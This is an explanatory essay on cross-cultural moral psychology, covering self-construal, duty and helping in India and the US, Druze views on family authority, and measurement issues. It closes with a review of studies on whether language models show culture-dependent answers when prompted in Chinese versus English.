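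Joan Miller, who had worked with Shweder in Bhubaneswar, found that this difference affects how people explain wrongdoing. A Hindu participant told her about a lawyer whose passenger had hit his head in a motorcycle accident. The lawyer left the man at a hospital without speaking to a doctor and went on to court, and the passenger died. When Miller asked other people to explain this and similar acts, Americans attributed them to the wrongdoer's character 36 per cent of the time and to circumstances 17 per cent. For Indians, the figures were 15 and 32 per cent. The Indians gave much more weight to the lawyer's duty to be in court, though they may still have thought he was wrong to put it before his duty to the passenger.

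Markus and Kitayama also use the theory to explain a puzzling result about hypothetical reasoning. Alfred Bloom gave people a short text saying that some parents punish bad behaviour and others reward good behaviour. According to the text, both methods teach children to respect morality, but punishment may lower a child's self-esteem. When he asked what the methods had in common, 97 per cent of Americans chose the expected answer, that both can teach respect for morality, compared with 55 per cent of people in Taiwan and 65 per cent in Hong Kong. Many of the others explained from experience why one method was better or why neither worked. Later interviews showed that most of them had understood the text but thought the expected answer would be misleading because they did not believe it.

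Markus and Kitayama suggest that a person with an interdependent self first asks what the questioner wants from her, and assumes that nobody would raise such a subject without wanting her considered opinion. They add that Taiwanese and Japanese children do better than Americans on mathematics problems that require hypothetical reasoning, where the children know they are being tested. Other researchers attributed some of Bloom's findings to poor translation. Even if Markus and Kitayama are right about how the respondents think, the reason may be less practice with that kind of test, as it was among the Vai and probably among Luria's villagers, so it is not clear that the self plays a part.

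Later experiments give better evidence that self-construal affects thinking. Kitayama and Salvador (2024) report in *Cultural Psychology: Beyond East and West* that people pay more attention to context when psychologists temporarily lead them to think of themselves as interdependent. This also suggests that many people can think of themselves as either independent or interdependent, and that cultures differ partly in which comes more readily.

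### Choices made by a mother

If people with independent selves want to express their preferences, they can be expected to work harder at things they have chosen. Iyengar and Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, tested whether this is equally true of people with interdependent selves. The better-known of their two studies involved Anglo-American and Asian American children aged seven to nine. According to Stanford Magazine's *Planet Cardinal*, this "Mom study" partly reflected Sheena Iyengar's feelings about growing up as a Sikh American.

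The children solved anagrams in San Francisco's Japantown, according to the writer Ethan Zuckerman's notes from a talk by Iyengar. One group chose which anagrams to solve and which markers to write with. The experimenter chose for a second group, and a third group worked on anagrams their mothers had picked. Iyengar and Lepper studied the children's intrinsic motivation, meaning how much they wanted to do the task for its own sake. Anglo-American children were most motivated when they had chosen for themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when their mothers had chosen. Across the two studies, Iyengar and Lepper found the same contrast whether an authority figure or a peer made the choice, as long as the Asian American children trusted that person.

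Trust matters because the result might otherwise look like obedience. According to *To increase engagement, offer less*, a later article on children's motivation, both groups were more motivated by their own choice than by the experimenter's, although the difference was smaller among the Asian American children. So they did not simply like being told what to do. Perhaps they wanted to do well at something their mothers had picked, or perhaps they expected their mothers to know what they would enjoy. In the second case, they still cared about their own preferences but relied on someone else to act on them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also compares ethnic groups, so it cannot show by itself that self-construal caused the difference.

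Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let your preference be your guide*, extended this research to India. They note that Americans tend to assume people choose what they prefer, and express themselves and take control by choosing. In six studies with middle-class participants, they found that Indians' choices followed their personal preferences less closely than North Americans' choices did. If an Indian student picks a pen she likes less, an observer who assumes that choices reveal preferences will misunderstand both her tastes and her reasons.

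### When failing to help is wrong

Many people would say that we must be just but may choose whether to be kind. On this view, someone who steals a stranger's wallet does wrong, but someone who won't lend a stranger his phone is only unhelpful. Joan Miller suspected that this view is more common among Americans than among other people.

Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990), in *Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States*, told 400 Indian and American adults and children about people who failed to help someone. In some stories the other person's life was in danger, and in others the need was moderately serious or minor. A third of the participants heard about parents and their young children, a third about best friends, and a third about strangers. Like Turiel, the researchers asked whether the person had an obligation that did not depend on local rules, and whether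 failing to help was anyone else's business.

Indians tended to treat the failure to help as a moral wrong in all nine combinations, while Americans did so in only four: the three in which someone's life was in danger, and the one in which a parent failed to meet a child's moderately serious need. In the other five, including the one in which a friend had a moderately serious need, Americans mostly saw helping as a personal decision. For example, an American might think less of a man who would not comfort his best friend before an operation, but still consider the choice his to make.

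This result supports the idea that Indians and Americans differ in what they count as a moral matter, and it avoids some of the objections to the Bhubaneswar study. Neither group needed special beliefs about food or spirits to see that the person in the story needed help and did not get it. But a participant who says that everyone must always help may be stating an ideal. Sachdeva and colleagues describe another study, in which Indian college students were more willing overall than American ones to donate bone marrow, but both groups became less willing when the patient was further away. Indians may therefore recognise a duty to distant people without feeling it as strongly as a duty to those nearby.

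The answers about strangers are also hard to explain with the interdependent self alone. Markus and Kitayama expected people with interdependent selves to reserve most of their attention for the in-group, but Miller's Indian participants thought it wrong to refuse help even to a stranger with a minor need. The participants may have drawn on a more general idea of duty, which Sachdeva and colleagues connect with Hinduism.

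### The wedding rings

Because a duty to help is easier to accept when it does not conflict with anything else, Miller also used stories in which a person could help only by breaking another moral rule. In one, a man has to deliver the rings to his best friend's wedding but can get there only by stealing a train ticket from someone's coat pocket. Sachdeva and colleagues report that 91 per cent of Indian adults said he should steal it, compared with 46 per cent of Americans. The Indians were no less likely than the Americans to say that stealing is wrong in general.

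Heinz steals to save a life, but this man's only excuse is that his friend is counting on him. Kohlberg's manual would probably place that reason at stage 3, where people try to meet the expectations of those close to them. But someone who gives that reason may also believe that everyone, in any culture, must be loyal to their friends. That person would be appealing to a general principle, and the low score would reflect Kohlberg's assumption that justice takes priority over loyalty.

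Nearly half the Americans also sided with the friend, so the two groups do not follow opposite moral codes. A single story also cannot show why they answered differently. Missing a wedding may have more serious consequences in India, where weddings often matter a great deal to both families. Indians and Americans might then agree on how to weigh a friend's need against a stranger's property, and disagree only about how badly the friend needs the rings. This objection applies less to Miller's experiment on helping, which varied how serious the need was.

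Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that an interdependent self goes with a morality of duties owed to others, and an independent self with a morality of rights that people can claim. In *Moral lives across cultures*, the psychologist Cecilia Wainryb describes this as a contrast between protecting personal choice and fulfilling the expectations of a role. The wedding story shows that the contrast is too simple, because each group had to consider both. The man who owns the ticket has a right to it, and everyone else has a duty not to take it. The friend can also claim a right to the help he was promised.

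### Doing one's duty willingly

Americans often see duty as opposed to what a person wants. If a woman visits her aunt only because her family expects it, many would say she is not acting freely, and might admire her less than someone who visited on impulse. Miller argues that this opposition is not universal. A person can accept an expectation so fully that she wants to fulfil it, and Miller thinks this is common where people see helping as part of a role.

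In 1994 Miller and David Bersoff asked people to judge someone who had helped a neighbour. Sachdeva and colleagues report that Americans gave more moral credit to a person who had helped on their own initiative than to one who had been prompted, while Indians did not make this distinction. According to *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, an overview of research by Miller and her colleagues, Americans also expect people to get more satisfaction from acting autonomously than from meeting social expectations. Indians expect high satisfaction in both cases, which suggests that they value personal choice as well as duty.

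Ronnie Janoff-Bulman and Hallie Leggatt found that Latino students in the United States saw themselves as having more obligations to distant relatives and friends than European American students did, and found it more satisfying to fulfil them. Latinos who fulfilled more of these obligations were also more satisfied with their lives, while among European Americans the correlation was negative. The researchers could not tell from the correlation whether obligations made people happier or happier people took on more of them.

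Markus and Kitayama describe a similar ideal in Japan, where parents praise a child who is *sunao*, or willingly and openly cooperative. These parents think a child expresses and develops herself by working with others, though an American might hear the word as praise for giving in. In *What Drives Whom?*, Hernandez and Iyengar propose a related distinction between personal and collective agency. They expect people from cultures that stress independence to see themselves as the source of their actions, and people from cultures that stress interdependence to act more readily as part of a group. On this view, the Asian American children who worked on their mothers' anagrams could still have been acting as agents.

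Miller's argument does not refute every theory that treats autonomy as a universal need. Self-determination theory, the leading such theory in psychology, allows that people can act autonomously when they do what others expect, if they have internalised the expectation and endorse it. Its defenders can say that Miller's Indian participants have done this. They also claim that people internalise expectations less when adults present those expectations as conflicting with autonomy. In *Culture and the development of views of agency*, Goyal, Wice and colleagues test this claim in three studies of children's storybooks, parents and children. Storybooks are useful to study because a child who hears every night about a hero who defies his family may learn to regard duty and freedom as opposites.

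Even if people can want to do their duty, some who say they want to may not mean it. A young wife who tells an interviewer that she is happy to look after her husband's parents may be giving the answer expected of someone in her role. Miller's studies show that people in India think duty and satisfaction can go together, but they do not show how often the two go together in a particular family.

### Testing the contrast between East and West

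Researchers soon began to measure self-construals with questionnaires that ask people how strongly they agree with statements about being unique or respecting a group's decisions. Markus and Kitayama's theory seems to imply that Americans will score higher than East Asians on independence and lower on interdependence. Researchers have since given such questionnaires to language models.

In 2002 Daphna Oyserman, Heather Coon and Markus Kemmelmeier published a meta-analysis of many studies on individualism and collectivism, the values that are supposed to go with independent and interdependent selves. On average, European Americans valued personal independence more than people in other countries and felt less duty to their in-groups. But they were no less collectivist than the Japanese or Koreans, and no more individualist than African Americans or Latinos. Among East Asians, only the Chinese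 differed greatly from European Americans in both individualism and collectivism.

The finding about Japan was a serious problem because Japan was Markus and Kitayama's leading example. In a published reply, Kitayama argued that attitude questionnaires measure culture poorly, since culture exists in everyday practices and shared meanings as well as in opinions people can report. People also tend to judge themselves against the people around them, so a Japanese woman who considers her friends' feelings all day may give herself a middling score because everyone she knows does the same.

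This reply is reasonable, and Cousins's experiment had already shown how much the wording of a question can affect a self-description. But researchers who reject the questionnaires because Japan scores too low cannot rely on similar ones that give the expected result for China. The theory then depends largely on experiments, many of which compared North American and East Asian students and cannot show whether the contrast applies elsewhere.

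Vivian Vignoles and a large international team tried to improve the questionnaires instead. For a study published in 2016, they developed a new one with 2,924 students in 16 countries, then tested it on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. The answers did not fit a single scale from independent to interdependent. The team needed seven, each of which concerns a different part of life:

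- seeing oneself as different from others or similar to them;
- feeling self-contained or connected to others;
- making one's own decisions or being open to influence;
- relying on oneself or depending on others;
- behaving consistently or varying with the situation;
- expressing oneself or keeping the peace;
- putting one's own interests first or being committed to others.

Markus and Kitayama had predicted some of the differences between regions, but cultural groups combined the seven dimensions of selfhood in many ways, and no region was simply independent or interdependent. The combinations were related to a country's wealth, its religious heritage, and how individualist or collectivist it was.

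The experiments in this section also concern different items on the list. Cousins's self-descriptions are mostly about consistency, the mothers' anagrams about openness to influence, and the wedding rings about commitment to others. A person might therefore steal the ticket for her friend and still refuse to let her mother choose a puzzle for her. Earlier researchers often took one of these results as evidence about the whole interdependent self, but Vignoles's findings suggest that they should have tested each claim separately.

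### Interdependence outside East Asia

Kitayama now accepts much of the criticism but keeps the central distinction. He and Cristina Salvador write that most cultures outside East Asia and the West seem to fall between the two prototypes. They think the self is fundamentally interdependent in the Arab world, Latin America and South Asia as well as in East Asia, but that people in each region show this interdependence differently. People emphasise honour in the Arab world, emotional expression in Latin America and argument in South Asia, while East Asians are more likely to play down their own merits.

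Kitayama and Salvador explain these differences by the principle that a behaviour's meaning depends on its context. A man who speaks proudly of his achievements may want to show that he is exceptional, or he may be defending his family's reputation. A woman who talks warmly and openly about her feelings may be expressing her inner self or looking after her friends. An American researcher who takes confidence and emotional openness as signs of independence would misread the man defending his family and the woman looking after her friends. Kitayama and Salvador trace these regional styles to several thousand years of adaptation to different environments, though this historical claim is harder to test.

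The new account explains why people in Latin America might look independent on a questionnaire, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. If both boasting and modesty can be signs of interdependence, a researcher needs separate evidence of what each behaviour is for. She could test whether people boast more when someone insults their family than when someone insults only them. Without such a test, she could describe any result as another form of interdependence.

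Moral obligations also vary within East Asia. Takamatsu, Park and Matsuo (2024), in *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries*, argue that China, Japan and South Korea share a philosophical heritage but emphasise different parts of it. In China, the central duty is filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, and people may extend it to friends and colleagues. In one study, Chinese students harshly judged strangers who broke the law but were forgiving when their own parents did wrong, whereas American students were not. In Japan, people apply such obligations to a narrow circle. They mainly try to avoid annoying strangers, which often means leaving other people's problems alone. Koreans distinguish less sharply between public and private life, and can feel family-like obligations to people outside the family once a bond has formed.

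Takamatsu and colleagues note that Japan came last among 142 countries in a ranking of how readily people help strangers. By contrast, Miller's Indian participants thought it was wrong to refuse a stranger even minor help. These findings are not directly comparable, because the ranking measured behaviour and Miller measured judgements. But if people in Japan and India both have interdependent selves, researchers cannot infer from a community's interdependence whom its members think they must help. They also cannot assume that all members agree, since moral reasoning varied with social class among the Indian children Pandya and colleagues studied.

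## Druze women who judge their community's rules unfair

Husbands and wives may disagree about their duties even though they share a religion, a village and a house. A woman who stays at home because her husband forbids her to take an evening class may still think he is wrong to forbid it. To test whether obedience reflects agreement, Cecilia Wainryb and Elliot Turiel asked Druze men and women in northern Israel who should get their way in family disputes, and why.

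### Who should give way

The Druze are a religious minority whose faith grew out of Islam. Turiel explains in *The Culture of Morality* (2002) that the Druze in the research lived in fairly isolated villages, where descent passed through the male line and men had authority over their families. Families arranged marriages, and a husband could divorce easily but a wife could not. Most women did not wear the veil, but custom forbade trousers, short sleeves, make-up, swimming at beaches and dancing in mixed company. Psychologists who divide cultures into individualist and collectivist would call the Druze collectivist and expect them to think a lot about duty and fairly little about personal freedom.

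Wainryb and Turiel report two studies in *Dominance, Subordination, and Concepts of Personal Entitlements in Cultural Contexts* (1994). In one, they interviewed 88 adolescent boys and men from Druze and Jewish communities in Israel. In the other, they interviewed Druze girls and women in three groups, with average ages of nearly 13, 17 and 38.

The interviewers described disagreements about work, education, household tasks, friendships and leisure. In one story, a woman wants to attend a class and her husband objects that it is a waste of time. A paired story reverses their roles. Other pairs describe a disagreement between a father and his daughter or son.

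Reversing the roles in each conflict separates respect for other people's wishes from respect for rank. Most of the Druze, male and female, said that a wife should give up her class if her husband objected, but that a husband should go to his even if his wife objected. Putting family harmony before personal wishes can't alone explain these answers, because it would require the husband to give up his class too. The Druze gave the same answers about fathers and daughters. A son, however, could do as he liked even if his father objected.

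People also gave different reasons in the two versions. When the husband objected, they talked about the wife's role and his authority, but when the wife objected, they mostly said the decision was his personal choice. So the Druze had a clear idea of personal freedom and thought men were entitled to it.

Almost all the Jewish participants, who were secular, said that a wife should decide for herself, and a smaller majority said the same about a daughter. The two communities differed greatly even though they live in the same country, so the research doesn't show that culture is unimportant. Wainryb and her colleague Holly Recchia accept that where people grow up matters to their moral lives.

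### Obeying without agreeing

The Druze women said a wife should give way to her husband as much because of what he might do as because of her role. He might divorce her, throw her out, hurt her or keep her from her children. According to Wainryb, most of the girls and women also said the men's demands were unfair and violated the rights of wives and daughters. Many of them must therefore have thought both that the wife should stay at home and that her husband was wrong to make her. A researcher who recorded only what wives did would have counted these women as supporters of the rule.

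In a later study, Wainryb and Turiel asked Druze adolescents and adults to judge both the wife's choice and the husband's demand in the same story. A woman wants to speak at a public meeting, but her husband tells her not to because it would shame the family. Most participants said that she should not speak, but also that he should not stop her. When a husband restricted his wife's religious freedom, most said that she should go ahead anyway. They apparently thought that a husband's authority had limits, but that a wife might sometimes be wise to obey him even when he exceeded them.

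Turiel also describes interviews about someone who takes a job in another town or rents a flat to live alone. Most participants disapproved if the person was a woman and approved if it was a man. Yet most said a woman could do these things if their culture allowed it, or in a country where it was common. By Turiel's test, they were treating the restriction as a convention, but people can still judge a convention unfair. When the interviewers asked them to compare the restrictions on men and women directly, most adults and about 40 per cent of adolescents called the difference unfair.

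A person's sex did not always predict their answer. A fourteen-year-old boy said he could see that girls would want the same rights as boys, but that the existing arrangement was better for him. A girl of the same age said that a woman needs someone to tell her what to do. Adults objected to the unequal restrictions more often than adolescents did, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that people gradually absorb their community's view as they grow up.

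### How much position explains

Wainryb and Turiel conclude that people in hierarchical communities also claim personal entitlements, and that a person's place in the hierarchy shapes moral judgement. The mirror-image stories are good evidence for the first claim, and they also show that people judged the same wish differently depending on the character's rank.

The effect of the participants' own rank is less clear. Druze men and women largely agreed about who should decide, and adults of both sexes complained of unfairness in the interviews about jobs and flats. Kristin Neff found a clearer difference between the sexes when she interviewed people aged ten to twenty in India. Most participants of both sexes said that a husband could take music lessons instead of helping his wife with the chores. About as many of the girls and young women said that a wife could do the same, but fewer of the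 boys and young men did.

Carr (2021), in *Social Hierarchy as Moral Question*, interviewed sixty men in rural Lebanon, who applied the idea of equality most firmly to people in their own position. They consistently supported equality in a disagreement between two men. They also spoke of equality between husbands and wives, but treated the wife's rights as more open to adjustment. Some defended inequality at work by appealing to social roles or biology.

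Men also supported women's rights in Masroori's *Behind the Veil* (2023), a study of 32 Iranians who had recently moved to Australia. Most of the men and most of the women rejected Iranian laws that restrict women's travel, work, property after divorce and choice about the hijab. People who leave a country may like its laws less than those who stay, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common these views are in Iran. But they show that people can grow up under such laws without accepting them.

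The strongest conclusion from the Druze research is that obeying a rule is weak evidence of agreeing with it. The anthropologist Mattison Mines found something similar among Indian adults. Many had goals that conflicted with what their families expected, but put them off until later in life, when relatives could no longer threaten to disinherit them. Fear is only one possible reason to obey a rule without being convinced it is right. Halabi, in *The Faith, the Honor of Women, the Land*, argues that Druze women accept a sexual double standard as part of a "patriarchal deal", in which they give up sexual freedom and gain access to higher education.

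### Are people copies of their culture?

Wainryb thinks cultural psychologists describe people as "exchangeable copies" of one another. If people learn a single moral outlook from their community's elders and practices, any well-taught member should be able to speak for the rest. On this view, a dissenter is someone whose upbringing failed or who belongs to another group. Wainryb objects that they have not explained how someone raised among the same practices as everyone else might come to reject one of them. Her objection applies more to Shweder's account of local guardians than to the culture cycle, which at least allows for resistance.

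Cultural psychologists can divide a society into smaller communities, such as the social classes that Haidt compared in Brazil and Philadelphia. This captures some real differences, but Wainryb and Recchia point out that it keeps the original assumption for each smaller group. Dividing the society by class would not explain a quarrel between a Druze husband and wife, who belong to the same village and household.

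Researchers can also measure how individualist or collectivist each person is, which is an improvement because it allows for differences between people from the same country. Wainryb and Recchia describe a study in which Chinese participants judged lying out of modesty more favourably than Americans did. Within both countries, people who scored higher on collectivism and lower on individualism also tended to judge it more favourably. But a single score cannot describe a Druze woman who talks about duty when a husband objects and about freedom when a wife does. She might score in the middle on individualism, which would not match her reasoning about either story.

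### Complaint without rebellion

In 1998 the anthropologist Usha Menon and Richard Shweder published a study of Hindu women in Bhubaneswar, Odisha, that challenges the view that discontent is a demand for equality. According to a summary by Wainryb, who disagrees with them, the women felt unappreciated and were unhappy with parts of their daily lives, and they showed it by dragging their feet, complaining loudly and withholding advice. Menon and Shweder say these are the ordinary ways confident women express displeasure with their families.

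In their account, the women value chastity, duty, self-discipline and domestic service much more than liberty and social equality. They see serving the household as a source of moral standing and power. The way they protest supports the point about power, since withholding advice helps a woman only if her family depends on it.

Menon and Shweder's reply is worth taking seriously, because outsiders may be as wrong to infer that a woman who complains rejects the whole arrangement as they are to infer that a woman who obeys accepts it. Employees often complain about their managers without wanting to abolish management. Joan Miller claims more generally that dissent is often about fairly superficial parts of a practice and leaves people's deeper commitments unchanged.

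Wainryb asks what Menon and Shweder would accept as evidence of real opposition. If they treat every complaint as superficial, no complaint could count against their view. Wainryb herself suggests remaining sceptical when women who live in deprivation say they consent, because people with few options may stop wanting what they cannot have. This certainly happens, but her position has a similar weakness, since a critic who applies the idea freely can dismiss any woman who says she is proud of her role. Wainryb admits that the idea is controversial and that some writers find it patronising.

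An elderly Bedouin woman in Egypt, whose story the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod recorded, partly fits both interpretations. As a young woman, she fought off three marriages her father tried to arrange. She screamed, ran away to her uncle's house and once refused food for twelve days. Later she accepted an arranged marriage to a man she approved of. She evidently did not think a daughter must always obey her father, but her conduct does not show that she objected to arranged marriage itself. She did object to polygamy, partly because she thought it unfair.

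### Two ways of asking

Wainryb and Turiel's method partly determined what they could find. They gave everyone the same conflicts, so they could count the answers and change one detail at a time. Without stories that reversed the roles, they might never have learned that people defended a husband's choices as personal freedom. But a story about two people who want incompatible things encourages listeners to think about what each is entitled to, and questions that compare men's and women's restrictions make the inequality easy to notice. A woman may sincerely call the rules unfair when asked to compare them, even if she rarely thinks about fairness in daily life.

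In ethnographic conversation, people can choose their own subjects and explain what they are proud of. An interviewer who asks only who should decide about an evening class may never hear that a woman gains respect by running a household well. But in these conversations people often present their community's ideals to a visitor, and what they say depends on who else is listening. Turiel describes a village meeting in India about agricultural problems where the women sat silent. After the men left, fifteen or twenty women surrounded the anthropologist Joan Mencher and her colleagues and gave them a long list of grievances about the men.

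Mencher and Abu-Lughod were both ethnographers, so ethnography does not always make a community look harmonious. The difference in method also cannot fully explain why Wainryb and Menon disagree, because they studied different communities. Women in Bhubaneswar may really have been more content with their position than Druze women. To find out, researchers would have to use both methods with the same women, in private, and ask them what they would do if nobody could punish them for it.

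### What an average leaves out

Suppose a researcher asks a hundred villagers whether it is fair for a husband to decide if his wife may take a class. They answer on a scale from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair), and the invented results look like this:

| Answer | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (fair) | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| 4 (undecided) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 (unfair) | 8 | 40 | 48 |

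Only four people in the village are undecided, but the average is exactly 4, the same as in a village where all hundred people were undecided. A report that gave only the average would therefore make this village look undecided.

The researcher can distinguish the two villages by also reporting the spread of the answers. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers lie from the average, is about 2 points in the divided village and zero in the undecided one. But the spread does not show who disagrees with whom. If 24 men and 24 women had chosen 6, and another 24 of each had chosen 2, the average and the spread would be the same, although the men and women would no longer be on opposite sides.

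The researcher therefore needs to report people's positions as well. Separate averages, about 5.3 for men and 2.7 for women, show the division between the sexes, but only the full table also shows the eight women who think the rule fair and the eight men who do not. In a real village, the researcher might also need to separate young wives from the older women who run their households.

The findings also depend on which question the researcher asks. Suppose 90 of the 100 villagers also say that the wife should stay at home if her husband objects, and the other 10 say she should go to the class. A study that asked only this question would find that nearly all the villagers agree. But 48 villagers think the husband's power is unfair, and at most 10 of them say she should go. So at least 38 think she should obey a demand they consider unfair, and the researcher can identify them only by asking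 each person both questions.

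## Language models tested in Chinese and in English

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) asked whether a language model's answers to psychological questionnaires and tasks depend on the language of the questions. They predicted that its answers would fit Markus and Kitayama's interdependent self better in Chinese than in English, because its Chinese and English training texts were written by different communities.

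### GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5

Lu and colleagues tested a model from the American company OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Baidu. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) lists the versions as gpt-4-1106-preview and ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205. The researchers gave each model every measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, starting afresh each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

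Four measures assessed social orientation, or how far someone puts the group before the self. Three were questionnaires about collectivist values. The fourth, the Inclusion of Other in the Self Scale, shows pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees. The model had to pick the pair that best represented a person's relationship with family, friends, relatives or colleagues.

The other three measures concerned cognitive style. According to the review *Culture and Attention*, an analytic style, which focuses on objects, is dominant in Western Europe and North America, and a holistic style, which relates objects to their context, is dominant in East Asia. The models did three tasks:

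- they read short stories about someone's behaviour and rated how far personality or circumstances had caused it;
- they judged arguments that are valid but have an implausible conclusion, for example that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy;
- they estimated how likely a change was, for example that two kindergarteners who fight will become lovers as adults.

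In Chinese, both models chose circles with more overlap and agreed more with collectivist statements than in English. They also put more weight on circumstances, rejected the cigarette argument more often and rated change as more likely. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards".

The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether an insurance company should advertise with the slogan "Your future, your peace of mind" or "Your family's future, your promise". It was more likely to recommend the family slogan when asked in Chinese than in English. In an exploratory test, the researchers kept the questions in English but told the model that it was an average person born and living in China. Its answers were then close to those it had given in Chinese.

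### One statement in two languages

One questionnaire statement was "I respect decisions made by my group", according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. Lu and colleagues did not release their test items, but one possible Chinese version is *wo zunzhong wo suozai jiti zuochu de jueding*. This version translates "group" as *jiti*, which suggests a collective such as a school class or a work unit and forms part of the Chinese word for collectivism. The translator could instead use *qunti*, a more neutral word for a social group, or *tuandui*, which means a team. These words appear in different kinds of text in a model's training data, so the model's answer may depend on which one the translator picks.

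In an invented example, a model rates its agreement with a perfectly translated statement about interdependence on a scale from 1 to 7. In English, it answers 5 (slightly agree) in 80 runs and 6 (agree) in 20. In Chinese, it answers 5 in 40 runs and 6 in 60. The average is 5.2 in English and 5.6 in Chinese, so the model's answers are 0.4 points more interdependent in Chinese, but it agrees with the statement in both languages.

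Psychologists often measure such a difference with Cohen's *d*, which divides it by the standard deviation of the answers. Here the standard deviation is about 0.45, so *d* is about 0.9, and anything above 0.8 conventionally counts as large. But this standard deviation comes from repeated runs of one model, which vary much less than people do. If a sample of people had the same averages and a standard deviation of 1.3, *d* would be about 0.3. An effect that counts as large in behavioural science may therefore be a small change in the model's answers.

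A small change can still matter when the model has to choose between two options. If a company asks for one slogan, a slight shift in probabilities may determine which one it gets.

### Eight newer models

In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) doubted that the results would hold for other models and questions. They tested four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B). They did not have the original items, so they wrote new ones based on the scales that Lu and colleagues had cited.

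| Task | Items | Models whose answers differed between languages |
|---|---|---|
| How likely a situation is to improve | 60 | DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B, slightly higher in Chinese |
| What caused someone's behaviour | 30 | Qwen3-30B, higher in Chinese; GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5, slightly lower |
| Whether to accept an argument | 30 | None |
| How a relationship will develop | 30 | GPT-4.1, higher in Chinese; Kimi K2, lower |
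| Overlapping circles | 4 | ERNIE 4.5 (too few items for a statistical test) |

Most of these differences were tiny. The largest, for Qwen3-30B, was a little over half a point on a seven-point scale. No model differed between languages on every task, and on two tasks the models that did differ shifted in opposite directions. Sun and Wang therefore call the tendencies fragile. They also argue that if one sentence about being Chinese can reverse a tendency, it cannot be very deeply ingrained in the model.

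Sun and Wang have a good point about the number of items, since Lu and colleagues used only four arguments and four questions about change. Repeating a question 100 times gives a precise estimate of how a model answers that question, but it doesn't show how the model would answer a different one. Sun and Wang also say that Lu and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the 100 runs can't be treated as 100 independent respondents.

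However, the new experiments test the original claim less directly than the critique suggests. The first was meant to replace the three collectivism questionnaires. In one item, a model read about two people in a disagreement and rated how likely they were to eventually get on better. This measures optimism about change rather than collectivism, since a woman devoted to her family may still expect her brothers to keep quarrelling.

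In the second experiment, Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so on their account too, little difference between the languages should have remained. A sample prompt also includes instructions not to assume anything about cultural background and to give a neutral rating when a story lacks detail, which would make most answers more alike.

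The overlapping-circles test is the closest replication, because Sun and Wang used the original picture. ERNIE 4.5 still answered differently in the two languages, but GPT-4.1 did not. This is some evidence that OpenAI's newer model has lost the tendency, though the test had only four items. Sun and Wang did not test the two model versions that Lu and colleagues used, so where the results differ, they cannot tell whether the newer models or the new questions caused the difference.

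*Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined to publish the critique. According to Sun and Wang, its editors replied that the critique did not "fundamentally challenge or criticize its conclusions to the extent we look for". Lu and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the critique in print. In their comments to Dolan three months later, Zhang and Lu cautioned against generalising to other models or versions. They also said they did not think AI possesses culture in the way people do, and that the tendencies probably reflect patterns in the training text.

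### The model's country and the prompt's language

Both studies mainly compared languages, but *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also compared the models' countries of origin. The researchers gave each of eight tasks to an American and a Chinese model in both languages, with 100 runs for each combination. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 did the text tasks, and DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0 drew the pictures. They set the temperature to 1, so the answers varied more from run to run.

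The table compares the main results with the differences psychologists have found between East Asians and North Americans. The first number in each pair is for the Chinese model or the Chinese prompt.

| Measure | Human pattern | Chinese and American models | Chinese and English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects in a drawn landscape | East Asians draw more | Reversed (8.1, 11.5) | Same (10.7, 8.9) |
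| Height of the horizon | East Asians draw it higher | Reversed (520, 533 pixels) | No reliable difference |
| Objects mentioned when describing a scene | East Asians mention more | Same (12.3, 8.7) | Reversed (10.1, 10.9) |
| Blaming an individual | North Americans do so more | Reversed (4.75, 4.67) | Same (4.68, 4.74) |
| Blaming the group | East Asians do so more | Same (3.17, 2.81) | Same (3.05, 2.93) |
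| Pairing things by relationship, such as a seagull with the sky | East Asians do so more | Reversed (6.0, 8.1) | No reliable difference |
| Emotion in a picture of success | Americans prefer excitement, East Asians calm | Same | Reversed |
| Choosing a big smile as ideal | Americans do so more | Reversed (78%, 60%) | Same (65%, 73%) |
| Wanting to feel excited | Americans want it more | Reversed (4.65, 4.00) | Same (4.12, 4.52) |
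| Wanting to feel calm | Chinese people want it more | Same | Reversed (4.72, 4.93) |
| Excited words in describing an ideal state | Americans use more | Reversed (1.88, 0.06) | Same (0.44, 1.50) |
| Calm words in describing an ideal state | East Asians use more | Same | Reversed (1.90, 2.83) |

On five of these twelve measures, the Chinese models differed from the American ones in the same direction as people do, and on the other seven they differed in the opposite direction. Switching the prompt between Chinese and English produced a difference in the same direction as in people on six measures, the opposite difference on four and no reliable difference on two. Random guessing would match the human directions about as often.

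Some of the matches are also weak evidence of a cultural effect, because a model that gives higher ratings to everything will match the human pattern on one of two opposite measures and reverse it on the other. English prompts raised the ratings for excitement, as expected if English made the models more American, but they also raised the ratings for calm. ERNIE 4.5 likewise scored higher than GPT-4o on both feelings, and on blaming both the individual and the group.

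On the pairing task, the language of the prompt seemed to make no difference on average because the two models' scores shifted in opposite directions. ERNIE 4.5 scored 5.3 in Chinese and 6.8 in English, while GPT-4o scored about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English, as calculated from the overall averages. Only GPT-4o shifted in the direction that Lu and colleagues would expect.

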